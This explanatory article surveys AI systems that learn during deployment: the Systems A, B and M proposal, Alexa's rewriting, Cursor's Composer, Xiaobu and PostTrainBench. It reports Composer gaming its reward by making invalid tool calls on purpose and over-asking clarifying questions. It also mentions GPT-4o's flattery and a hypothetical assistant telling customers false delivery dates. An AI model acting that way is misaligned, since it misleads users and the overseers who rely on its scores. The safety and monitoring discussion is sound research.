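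### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux and colleagues propose a more general learner with three parts. System A learns from observation, System B learns from action, and System M controls when each of them learns and from what.

**System A** builds a model of the world from what it sees, hears or reads. Babies of six months can tell individual monkeys' faces apart, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost this ability, although nobody has taught them to. In AI, the usual method is to hide part of the data and train a model to predict it from the rest. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

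E[L(f_θ(x_in), x_tar)],

where x_in is the visible part, x_tar is the hidden part, f_θ(x_in) is the model's output, L measures how wrong it is, and E means the average over the data. The first round of a language model's training works this way. It handles huge amounts of data well, but it has no means of deciding which data to get next, and it struggles to tell causes from coincidences.

**System B** learns by trying things, as a child does when learning to walk. It looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

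J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)],

where r is the reward for taking action a_t in situation s_t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. System B can discover solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it often needs a huge number of attempts, and someone has to define the reward.

Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can predict what an action will do, so System B can rule out bad actions without trying them. System B can move a camera or press a button to get data that System A would not otherwise see. A robot needs both systems to copy a person opening a jar, because it has to work out what the person is doing and then find movements that achieve the same thing with a different body. Roboticists often avoid this problem by having a person steer the robot through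 the task, which limits how quickly it can learn new skills.

**System M** is the meta-control, and it would take over much of what engineers do in the pipeline, such as finding data, adjusting the training recipe and monitoring results. Dupoux and colleagues point out that in current AI, researchers, engineers and students are System M. They compare their version to the part of a computer network that decides where traffic should go without carrying any of it. System M doesn't process images or text itself. It follows a policy

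π(aᵐ | sᵐ),

which gives the meta-action aᵐ to take in the meta-state sᵐ.

The meta-state is a short summary of the learner's condition and surroundings. It includes internal measures, such as the learner's confidence, its prediction errors and how fast it is improving. It also includes signals from built-in detectors for important things in the surroundings, such as a face looking straight at the learner. A robot's meta-state would also include signals from its body, such as a low battery. Meta-actions connect and disconnect the other parts, switch them between working and learning, and set their targets or internal rewards.

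System M can also store experiences in an episodic memory and replay them later. This lets the system learn from a rare event more than once and mix new examples with old ones, which makes it less likely to forget what it already knew. Animals seem to do something similar. When a rat pauses in a maze, the brain cells that were active along its route fire again in sequence, much faster than the first time.

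Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M's core policy stay fixed while Systems A and B change throughout the system's life. They describe the policy as a table, produced by evolution, that determines when to explore, plan and act. They admit that this "may seem a bit extreme", since people learn new ways of learning at school. But they argue that a fixed System M could still pay attention to a teacher, judge whether to trust that teacher, and pass the lesson to Systems A and B. The signals System M needs can also be very simple. For example, a newborn's preference for faces amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background.

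A fixed table also avoids a regress in which each rule needs another rule to choose it, because System M never has to decide when to change its own policy.

### When the courier changes its tool

The table below shows what a very small System M might look like for the shop's assistant. The rules and numbers are invented.

| Meta-state | Meta-action |
|---|---|
| System A mispredicts under 10% of the tracking tool's replies | Keep working |
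| It mispredicts over 30% | Send parcel questions to staff, connect System B to the courier's test account and store every result |
| Memory holds 200 new examples | Disconnect the tool and train both systems on the new examples mixed with 800 old ones |
| It mispredicts under 10% of 50 examples kept out of training | Reconnect the assistant to customers |

On Tuesday, the courier changes its tracking tool. The tool now needs a postcode as well as a parcel number, and it returns numbers instead of phrases such as "out for delivery". System A had been mispredicting about two replies in 50, but now it mispredicts 31, or 62 per cent. System M therefore takes the assistant off parcel questions and starts it exploring.

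System B tries the parcel number alone, then with the customer's name, then with the postcode, and the last combination works. It looks up test parcels whose locations the courier has published, and the episodic memory stores each request, the reply and the parcel's actual location. During training, System A learns that a 4 means "out for delivery", and System B learns to include the postcode. The old examples help the assistant keep using the shop's other courier correctly. When the assistant passes the final check, it returns to service, and no engineer has had to diagnose the fault or label an example.

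This still depended on people, who chose the thresholds and arranged access to a test account. The rules in the table are also triggered only by surprises. If the tool had kept its old format but started giving delivery dates a day too early, System A would have detected nothing unusual in its replies. The assistant would have kept giving customers the wrong dates even if they complained, because this System M has no rule for complaints.

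### Finding the starting design

All three systems need a starting design, and each depends on the others. System A needs the data that System B's actions produce, System B needs System A's model of the world, and System M needs sensible error signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues suggest copying evolution. A set of numbers φ plays the part of genes and determines how each learner begins:

A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ).

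In the inner loop, the learner lives one life. System M directs the learning, and the environment supplies the experience:

A_{i+1}, B_{i+1} = Update(M, A_i, B_i, Env).

The outer loop scores the whole life with a fitness function and adjusts φ so that the next learners start from a better design. For the shop, a life might be a simulated year in which couriers change their tools, policies change and new products arrive. A learner would score well if it served customers well throughout the year, including the weeks after each change. The outer loop could therefore favour a System M that explores soon after a tool fails, rather than one that waits too long.

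This takes a lot of computation because each lifetime produces only one score. Suppose φ has 100 settings, and the outer loop tests each one by changing it slightly and running a lifetime. Luck affects the score of any single lifetime, so the outer loop runs each version ten times. Including the unchanged design, it needs 101 × 10 = 1,010 lifetimes to find one improvement, and about a million to find a thousand. More efficient searches need fewer lifetimes, but φ would have far more than 100 settings if it included the starting weights of a large model.

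The total computing time then depends on how long each life takes to simulate. If it takes one processor an hour, 1,024 processors could run a million lives in about 41 days, less than the 56 days Olmo 3 took on the same number of processors. But if each life needed as much computing as Olmo 3, even a million processors would take about 157 years. Dupoux and colleagues also expect to need millions of lives, each with millions of data points, and they say the known methods run into severe problems with large systems. They suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied and less predictable.

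Existing searches for new learning algorithms cover a tiny space of options. According to Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, even comparatively ambitious searches choose among options that about 100 bits can describe. By comparison, a ten-kilobyte program takes up 80,000 bits.

Simulation may also be a poor substitute for the world. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports their view that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. If they are right, a System M that evolved in a simulated shop could behave wrongly in a real one, and it would be unable to correct its behavior because its policy is fixed.

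### What researchers have built

Dupoux and colleagues propose a design but report no experiments. They think fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away. In their design, people would make only the fitness function and the environments by hand. This would remove a lot of engineering work, but people would still choose the goals and could reward the wrong thing.

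Researchers have built parts of System M separately. The agent in *When to Plan* (2026) learned when to react immediately and when to think ahead, and in three of five simulated tasks it divided its actions almost equally between the two. In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026), a small controller decides whether to add past experience to a language model's prompt and, if so, which experience. Like System M, it reads a short summary instead of the memories. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes a controller that monitors a training run and corrects it within set limits.

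The first two of these controllers learned their policies directly from task performance, without an outer loop over whole lifetimes. This suggests that at least part of System M could learn during use, although both controllers choose from short lists of options that people wrote.

In *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026) reports a larger part of such a system, a control layer added to a language model of about 398 million weights. Ganguli trained the model on three kinds of text in turn. The layer used only signals from the model's own training, and it removed 81 per cent of the forgetting that remained without it. Ganguli matches its components to Systems A and M, but hasn't published how the mechanism works, so other researchers can't rebuild it from the paper. The design also has no System B, and the model didn't select its own data, because Ganguli supplied the texts and their order.

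Nobody has yet shown that the full design works, and it isn't obvious how to show it. Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing a system with people, for example by counting the attempts it needs to learn a new video game, or the hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, objects that such tests measure results and can't show how a system got them. For example, an assistant that had seen the courier's new format during training might handle it at the first attempt and get an excellent score for learning without learning anything new during the test.

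A better test would cut off the tool's feedback. An assistant that learns from this feedback should then stop improving, while one that relies on earlier training should do about as well as before. Kalaitzidis also recommends comparing the system with one in which people control the switching, to see whether the system makes its own choices.

Kalaitzidis also objects that a fixed System M can't revise its rules for switching between kinds of learning, so it is less autonomous than its designers claim. This is true, but it matters only if the rules turn out to be inadequate, in which case engineers have to run the outer loop again or edit the table. Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, want future systems to set and revise their own goals as well. They ask what criteria a system should use to decide when to give up a goal, but they don't answer, and their design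 is also untested.

### Whether any of this is necessary

In February 2026, a month before the proposal appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a simpler route in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that existing kinds of training, plus what a model can learn within its context window, "may just be enough" for extremely capable AI. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. A new programmer may need six months to learn a company's code, but a model can read the code at the start of a task.

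Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a newcomer needs is already in the code. His video editors spend months learning what the audience likes, and much of that may not be written down anywhere. Amodei answered that a model could study past edits, read viewers' reactions and ask the staff questions. He also thought there was a good chance that AI companies would solve learning on the job within a year or two. This is much sooner than "decades", but the two forecasts are about different things, since a model could learn a video editor's job without being able to learn everything a child can.

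In reply to Amodei, Byrnes argues that a longer context window helps a model keep track of information but not build new ways of understanding. By this argument, no amount of text in GPT-2's context window would turn it into GPT-5, and no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become an expert. Byrnes also doubts that a model with fixed weights could understand and extend a completely new science from a textbook in its context window.

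Some readers disagreed. One asked why it shouldn't count as learning when an agent records what it learns in a database and can look it up at any time. Byrnes said people could call that learning if they liked, but it wasn't the kind the argument was about. Another reader suggested that a model could first learn something in its context window and then train on it. Byrnes accepted that such a system might work, but said the learning would then come from the program that gathers data and runs the training.

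That exchange suggests the strongest alternative to Systems A, B and M, which is to have an AI agent run that program and the rest of the pipeline, as engineers do now. The agent would in effect be System M, and the existing training methods would be Systems A and B. Byrnes's objection to longer context windows doesn't apply, because this system would change its weights.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks how much of a new paradigm AI needs. Dupoux and colleagues propose a partial change, keeping neural networks, prediction from observation and reinforcement learning. They mainly add a single controller that works while the system is in use, and an outer loop to design that controller.

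For the shop, the existing pipeline looks like the better choice. When the courier changed its tool, an agent could have read the courier's announcement, edited the connector and run the tests, without changing any weights. It could also have dealt with a problem nobody had put in a table. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents are reliable enough to do this without supervision, and a new architecture would have to pass the same kind of test.

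The case for the new design is stronger for robots in people's homes. Each robot would have to learn a different kitchen, mostly from video and its own mistakes, and might need to adjust within minutes. Sending its data to a central pipeline and waiting for a new model could be too slow, and many families wouldn't want the video to leave the house. But even in homes, a general model that reads instructions and keeps notes might do well enough.

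### Keeping control of a system that changes

Dupoux and colleagues warn that a system with more freedom to explore and learn is harder to keep to its intended goals. They suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to intervene in it or limit what it does. This would be easier if System M were a fixed table. An engineer could read the shop's four rules in a minute and add a fifth that forbids System B from exploring with real refunds. An AI agent acting as System M would be more flexible, but nobody could list in advance everything it might do.

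Auditing System M is not enough, though, because Systems A and B keep changing. In the courier example, System M could follow its rules perfectly while System B learned that customers complain less when it tells them their parcel will arrive tomorrow. Dupoux and colleagues recognise that internal rewards such as curiosity carry a danger like reward hacking, which they compare to addiction and self-harm in animals.

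LeCun's earlier design had a similar weakness. It included a fixed module to score how bad each situation is. A fixed module doesn't drift, but it can be wrong from the start, and *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that nobody knows how to build this one so that the system ends up kind and controllable.

Safety testing also becomes harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that testers now examine a fixed model, so their results remain valid until the next update. If a model learns from every customer, the results may soon be out of date. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that safety measures currently have the advantage of being applied last. If a model keeps learning after release, what it learns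 can undo them.

Copies of the same system will also come to behave differently as they learn. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe a coding assistant that becomes skilled at attacking software as a side effect of helping a security researcher. An attacker could also change a copy deliberately, by asking a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually alter which questions it will answer. Testing each copy after every change would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues think this is impossible when systems change often and differently for each user. They propose putting copies through many possible histories before release to see how they change, then monitoring the released copies for signs that they are changing in the same ways.

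Automated tests could probably run on every copy every night, but people who spend weeks trying to make a model misbehave could not do that for each copy. If the shop's nightly tests compared its assistant only with the previous night's version, the shop could approve a hundred small changes that added up to a large one. It should also compare the assistant with the version that people tested before release, and keep a copy of that version in case it needs to go back.

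## Field trials of systems that learn from their users

Some products have learned from their users for years, using much simpler methods than Systems A, B and M. The best-documented early case is Amazon's Alexa. When Alexa plays the wrong song, people often rephrase the request, which reveals what they meant. *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that collects these rephrased requests and uses them to correct other users' first attempts.

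### How a second attempt becomes a correction

The system takes three months of logs from millions of customers and groups the requests into sessions. Successive requests from one customer's device belong to the same session if they are no more than 45 seconds apart. A session ends in failure if the user tells Alexa to stop, or gives up after Alexa couldn't do what they asked. Every other session counts as a success, even if Alexa played the wrong song and the user didn't object.

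In an example from Ponnusamy and colleagues, Alexa mishears the album title "Despicable Me" as "stickable me" in three sessions:

- One user asks for "stickable me" twice and gives up.
- Another asks for "stickable me", then for "songs from stickable me", and then for "despicable me", which plays.
- The last asks for "stickable me", then for "the album stickable me", and then for "despicable me", which plays.

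Alexa heard the plain request for "stickable me" four times. The user repeated it once, gave up once, moved on to the "songs" version once, and moved on to the "album" version once, so each of these next steps has a probability of 0.25. The steps form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. The chain ends in either success or failure.

Let s be the chance that someone who starts with "stickable me" eventually asks for "despicable me". A repeat puts them back where they started, and giving up ends the session. The "songs" and "album" versions always led to "despicable me", so

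s = 0.25 × s + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.

This gives 0.75s = 0.5, so s is two-thirds. Requests for "despicable me" always succeeded, so its score as a correction is two-thirds × 1, or two-thirds. "Stickable me" never succeeded without a rephrase, so the system rewrites it as "despicable me" before the rest of Alexa processes it. The score may be too low, because the user who gave up may have wanted the same album.

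For any request a and possible correction b, the general formula is

score(a → b) = N(a, b) × P(success | b), with N = (I − Q)⁻¹.

Q is the table of probabilities of moving from one request to another, and I is the identity matrix. N(a, b) is the average number of times that a user who starts at a reaches b, by paths of any length. The system picks the b with the highest score, but leaves the request unchanged if it already does well enough. There are about a million interpretations of requests, far too many to calculate N directly, so the system approximates N for each starting point by following paths of up to five steps.

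The chain records what people settled for, which may not be what they wanted. For example, the system learned to turn "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for "carter four", probably because the newer album wasn't available and people asked for the older one instead. It also turned "play swaggy playlist" into "shuffle my songs".

### Results with real customers

Amazon tested the system by rewriting some requests and leaving others alone. Over two weeks, rewriting reduced defects by more than 30 per cent. Defects were exchanges that a separate model, trained on human labels, classified as leaving the user dissatisfied. Three months after release, rewrites that made results significantly better outnumbered those that made them significantly worse by 11.8 to 1. That ratio counts each distinct rewrite once, however often people used it, and leaves out those that made no clear difference.

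The 30 per cent applies only to requests that the system had a correction for. Liu, Guo and colleagues give later figures for a fuller version, which could also search for similar past requests or generate new wording. It rewrote between 5.2 and 5.3 per cent of Alexa's traffic. For comparison, it left unchanged a random 2 per cent of the requests it would have rewritten, and the defect rate was about 18 per cent lower in the rest. If these requests would otherwise have failed as often as any others, the system removed about 1 per cent of all Alexa's defects. They would probably have failed more often, so the true share is probably higher, but it can't exceed 18 per cent.

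A guardrail program ran every four hours to catch bad rewrites sooner than the daily learning run could. It withdrew any rewrite that left users dissatisfied more often than the original request did. For example, when the new Lil Wayne album arrives, the original request starts to succeed, and the guardrail can withdraw the correction. But annotators judged about 6.4 per cent of distinct rewrites to be bad, and the guardrail had removed only about 13 per cent of those. About a quarter of the rewrites it removed were fine.

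Annotators also checked the model that judges defects. On a sample of 20,000 requests, rewriting cut defects by 19.8 per cent according to the model and 17.1 per cent according to the annotators' labels. Alexa could now correct mistakes without people labelling each one first, but people still had to check whether the corrections were working.

### A correction that erased its own evidence

A working correction also changes the data that the system learns from next. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, describe what happens when Alexa mishears "play team" as "play theme". The system learns to rewrite this as "play team by lorde". Users get their song and stop rephrasing, so in the logs "play theme" appears to work. The system therefore drops the correction the next time it learns from the logs. The failures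 return, users start rephrasing again, and the cycle repeats.

Treating every rewrite as something the user said causes the opposite error. Suppose "play la da dee" works, but Alexa rewrites it as "play lady" and the user complains. The complaint then makes the original request look faulty.

The engineers compared how people reacted with and without each rewrite, and gave a rewrite more weight the more likely it was to be an improvement. In nearly six weeks of testing, the new version had 23 to 31 per cent fewer defects than the old one, depending on the language. It still responds slowly when a popular rewrite suddenly stops working, because the rewrite's long record of success outweighs the first complaints, and many people may get the wrong result before the system adjusts.

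### Working out which part failed

Rewriting fixes one request at a time. To prevent a whole class of mistakes, the system has to retrain the component responsible, and users' complaints rarely show which component that is. Liu, Guo and colleagues give the example of a user who says "play it will rain" so quickly that Alexa looks for a song called "evil rain". The user knows only that the song didn't play. If they repeat the request and pronounce "it will" carefully, the similar sound of the two requests suggests that the speech recogniser was at fault.

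MacLaughlin, Rumshisky and colleagues, in *Self-Healing Through Error Detection, Attribution, and Retraining*, built a prototype for a single kind of component, the classifiers that decide whether a request belongs to a domain such as books or shopping. It works in four steps:

1. A model picks out requests that seem to have left the user dissatisfied.
2. Hand-written filters discard those that fixed rules handled, since retraining a classifier wouldn't change them.
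3. Another model estimates whether the classifier caused the failure.
4. The system adds the blamed requests to the classifier's training data as examples of what doesn't belong in that domain.

The last step can't supply the right answer. If Alexa wrongly treated a request as being about books, the user's complaint shows that the request wasn't about books, but not what it was about.

The researchers chose a strict threshold for blame. At that threshold, about 85 per cent of the blamed requests in many domains were real classifier errors, but the model found only about 16 per cent of such errors. They then tested the retrained classifiers on labelled requests, not in a live trial. Performance improved in six of nine domains, significantly in five, and fell in the other three. The average gain in the five was 3.1 per cent, but most of it came from cinema times, which gained 10.8 per cent,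 while the other four averaged 1.2 per cent.

Blame assignment limited the drop in performance. In the general media domain, performance fell by 6.3 per cent with the full method, compared with 21.9 per cent when the researchers added dissatisfied requests without working out the cause. One reason it fell even with the full method is that the blame model had access to the whole conversation, while the classifier received only a single request. Some correctly blamed requests were ambiguous on their own, so training on them may have made the classifier less accurate.

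### A coding model that changes every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses feedback to change a model's weights directly. It began with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the reward teaches the model when to stay silent. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

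0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. The reward Cursor actually used was more complicated but worked on the same principle. In September 2025 the company reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before, with a fifth fewer interruptions.

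Someone also has to define what counts as accepting a suggestion. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes RLinf's open imitation of this method, which treats a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A careful programmer who reads for twelve seconds and then accepts would presumably teach the model that the suggestion was unwanted.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on whole tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training it mainly in simulated coding sessions. A simulation can copy the programmer's computer well, but copying the programmer is harder. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a further stage that uses real people:

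1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users.
2. Its software collects billions of tokens from their sessions and turns their responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including one based on real engineering work, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

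The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because this kind of training works best on attempts by the version being trained, and week-old data would record people's reactions to habits the model may no longer have. The tests matter because repeatedly changing the weights can make a model forget skills.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live trial and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
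|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are gains in a working product, and the shorter wait is an obvious benefit. The other two measures are less direct. An edit may stay in the code only because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it yet. Jackson and colleagues don't give the length of the trial or the number of users, so it's hard to tell how precise the two smaller figures are.

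### How Composer avoided bad scores

Both of the reward failures that Cursor disclosed came from gaps in the scoring. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and it sometimes makes an invalid tool call. Cursor originally discarded those examples from the training data. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30 per cent chance of completing a difficult task. Attempting the task earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

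In the other failure, Composer learned to respond to risky tasks with clarifying questions instead of edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not lower its score. Programmers do want questions when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile for Composer to stop asking and start editing. Staff saw in their monitoring that the share of responses with edits had fallen sharply, and they changed the reward to stabilise it.

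Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, and that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". They are partly right, because a simulated user might have answered clarifying questions forever without complaint. But a report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. By discarding invalid calls, Cursor's software presumably also discarded the evidence that those calls annoyed people. Real users are also an unreliable safeguard. OpenAI found that rewards based on their ratings helped make GPT-4o flattering.

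Cursor's staff make similar corrections in simulated training. They found Composer 2 leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal when it had other tools. They watch for such habits and occasionally add rewards to change them.

Agents have since taken over some of the surrounding work. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) reports a talk by Lee Robinson of Cursor, given after the release of Composer 2.5 in May. Cursor's researchers use fleets of agents to launch and monitor training runs, and models derived from Composer 2.5 help judge and reward other models. But the company also tests when an agent should push back and when it should trust a user who has confirmed a decision. Robinson said that different users want different balances, so someone has to choose a balance or decide how the model should adapt to each user.

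### Suggestions that follow recent clicks

Recommenders, which choose what to show each user, can learn from clicks. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that writes its suggestions instead of picking them from a catalogue. It runs in Xiaobu, a phone assistant with more than 150 million monthly users, made by the Chinese company OPPO. When someone opens Xiaobu, a small language model writes five requests they might want to make, and other software shows them up to three. The model learns every day from a moving window of recent clicks, and each new version goes into use only after validation.

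It also has a problem of credit, much like Alexa's problem of blame. If someone taps one suggestion, this reveals little about the other four. Shi and colleagues therefore score all five together, as a success if the user tapped any that appeared and as a failure otherwise. They also adjust for the people who tap most often, who would otherwise dominate the training data. Each user group gets the weight

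w = σ(average click rate − group's click rate) + 0.5,

where the rates are in percentage points and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. If the average is 1 per cent, a group with a rate of 2 per cent gets a weight of σ(−1) + 0.5, or about 0.77. A group with an average rate gets a weight of 1.

The full system raised the click rate from 0.95 to 1.61 per cent, 69 per cent above the previous production system. Shi and colleagues added its parts one at a time and tested each addition on live users for at least a week. Daily updates raised the click rate by 20.1 per cent over the same system without them. This is unusually direct evidence that learning in deployment can improve a product. However, daily updates provide more data as well as newer data, and the trial doesn't separate the two effects. It also doesn't show whether people were happy with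 what they got after tapping.

*A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that automates more of the decisions around a recommender. An AI agent receives a request with objectives and limits, proposes new recommendation strategies, tests them in live trials, and records the results to guide its next proposals. Human experts can block a strategy that would endanger the system, but they don't edit the strategies or judge whether they are beneficial. The agent makes that judgment itself, using the objectives in the request.

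### Enough users to learn from

In live use, people rarely let a system try the same task several times. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) defines the problem as one attempt at each task, followed by one piece of feedback. In simulated training, Composer makes several attempts at the same problem, which the training program can compare. A real programmer who gets a bad answer may move on. Alexa, Composer and Xiaobu make up for the lack of repeated attempts by learning from enormous numbers of users.

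Smaller companies can't do that. Suppose the shop wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement in its assistant and will accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. To detect a fall in its error rate from 10 to 4 per cent, it would need about 280 messages for each version, which would take almost three months at 200 Spanish messages a month. A fall from 10 to 8 per cent would need about 3,200 messages for each version, or more than two and a half years. If one Composer session in ten led to a dissatisfied follow-up, detecting a relative fall of 3.13 per cent in that rate would take roughly 140,000 sessions for each version.

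The shop could instead use an assistant that learns from many shops, but it may learn what suits most of them and get this one's policies wrong. Simulated customers would supply more feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) reports that a model improved over two rounds of learning from feedback from a user simulator, but real customers may react differently than the simulator does.

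### Who decides what counts as better

| System | What became automatic | What people still set |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa's rewriting | Finding failed requests, choosing corrections and withdrawing some bad ones | The definition of failure, and the labels that train and check the judge |
| Alexa's blame prototype | Blaming a classifier and adding its mistakes to the training data | The filters, the threshold for blame and which domains to include |
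| Cursor Tab | Learning when to show a suggestion | The acceptance rate to aim for |
| Composer | Turning responses into rewards and updating the weights | The reward formula, the tests and repairs to both |
| Xiaobu's suggestions | Learning from recent clicks every day | Clicks as the goal, and how much each group of users counts |
| A/B Agent | Proposing strategies and judging them by trial results | The objective, the limits and the checks for risk |

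The live trials show that products can improve from use without an engineer designing each change, but not that a system can choose what counts as an improvement. If Cursor had rewarded Tab with 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one, the average reward for a suggestion with probability p of acceptance would have been p − 0.5, and the model would have learned to make a suggestion only when it had at least an even chance of acceptance. The same programmers' responses would have produced an assistant that made fewer suggestions, and it too would have improved as measured by its own reward.

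Whether a threshold of 25 or 50 per cent is better depends on how much an interruption disrupts a programmer's work. A system could estimate this disruption and set the threshold itself, but someone would still have to give it a goal, such as saving time.

None of these systems showed that it could even notice a fault in its own reward. Composer's training kept favouring fewer and fewer edits until staff stepped in. A company could test for this ability by putting a known flaw into the reward for a copy of the system without telling it. The system would pass if it reported the flaw and proposed a better reward, and if people who then used both versions preferred the one trained on its proposal.

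## Benchmarks that give AI agents the engineers' work

In the products that learned from their users, engineers built the training loop and stepped in when it went wrong. The other way to need fewer engineers is to give their work to AI agents. Benchmarks test this by giving an agent a job engineers normally do and scoring the result. Post-training is the job with the most test results so far.

### Ten hours to train a model

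Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents a small base model, which is a model before post-training, and told them to make it as good as possible at one named test. They used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights each, and seven tests:

- AIME 2025: competition mathematics
- GSM8K: school arithmetic problems
- GPQA: graduate-level science questions
- HumanEval: completing short Python functions
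- BFCL: calling a software tool with the right values
- Arena-Hard: creative writing
- HealthBench: conversations about health

Each agent therefore had 28 separate jobs. For each one it had ten hours, internet access and a single H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. It got no starter code, training data or settings. It could run the test any number of times to check its progress, but it could not train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or submit a model that someone else had post-trained. Another AI agent then checked its code for cheating. A flagged run received the original base model's score.

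In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found a set of coding examples on the web, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and began training on about 203,000 of them. That would have taken nearly 15 hours, and the command timed out when the agent had about four hours left. The agent cut the training set to 20,000 examples, and training finished. The new model wouldn't load until the agent downloaded a missing file. It then solved 28.7 per cent of 150 problems, and 37.3 per cent after another round of training. The run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for Opus.

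An experienced engineer would probably have estimated the training time before starting. But the agent recovered from its own mistake and from a fault it hadn't caused, without anyone telling it what to do.

### How the scoring works

The overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests. Each test has the weight

w = 1 / (official score − base score),

where the official score belongs to the post-trained version that the model's developer released. Rank and colleagues then scale the weights so that they add up to 1. On AIME, the official models average 29.2 and the base models 1.7, a gap of 27.5 points. On BFCL, the tool-use test, the gap is 85.0 − 1.5 = 83.5 points. One point on AIME therefore counts for 83.5 / 27.5, or about three times as much as one point on BFCL. The scaled weights are 0.2265 and 0.0746.

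Under this rule, closing the whole gap between the base and official models on any one of the seven tests adds about 6.2 points to the overall score. For AIME the calculation is 0.2265 × 27.5, and for BFCL it is 0.0746 × 83.5. Closing all seven gaps adds about 43.6 points, the difference between the base models' overall score of 7.5 and the official models' 51.1. So subtracting 7.5 from an agent's score and dividing by 43.6 gives the average share of the gap that it closed.

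| | Score | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 | 0% |
| Base models with solved examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by November 2026 | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer, November 2026 | 39.0 | 72% |
| Official models | 51.1 | 100% |

The second row shows that much of the early progress was easy. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, with no training, beat most of the agents in March. Base models often fail because they format their answers incorrectly. On GPQA, which is multiple choice, they scored 8.5 per cent, although random guessing would score 25. Training on a modest number of well-formatted answers fixes this. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily this way, and thought getting close to the official models would take harder methods. By that standard, the latest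 scores include some real improvement in what the models can do.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9, while the best agent in the conference version of *PostTrainBench* scored 27.9. In July 2026 the benchmark's team released a version that was harder to cheat on, so the March and November figures aren't strictly comparable. The score of 39.0 may not be the record, because *TrainExplorer* (2026), the source of the two November figures, doesn't compare its system with Claude Fable 5, which has also been tested on the benchmark, or with any model from the GPT-6 family.

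The average hides large differences between tests:

| Test | Base | Opus 4.6 | TrainExplorer | Official | Gap closed by TrainExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 | 35% |
| Arena-Hard | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 | 49% |
| HealthBench | 9.5 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 | 63% |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 | 79% |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 | 84% |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 | 87% |
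| BFCL | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 108% |

Agents do best on tasks such as tool calls, where the model mainly has to learn a format. They do worst on competition mathematics, where a correct format helps little if the model can't solve the problem.

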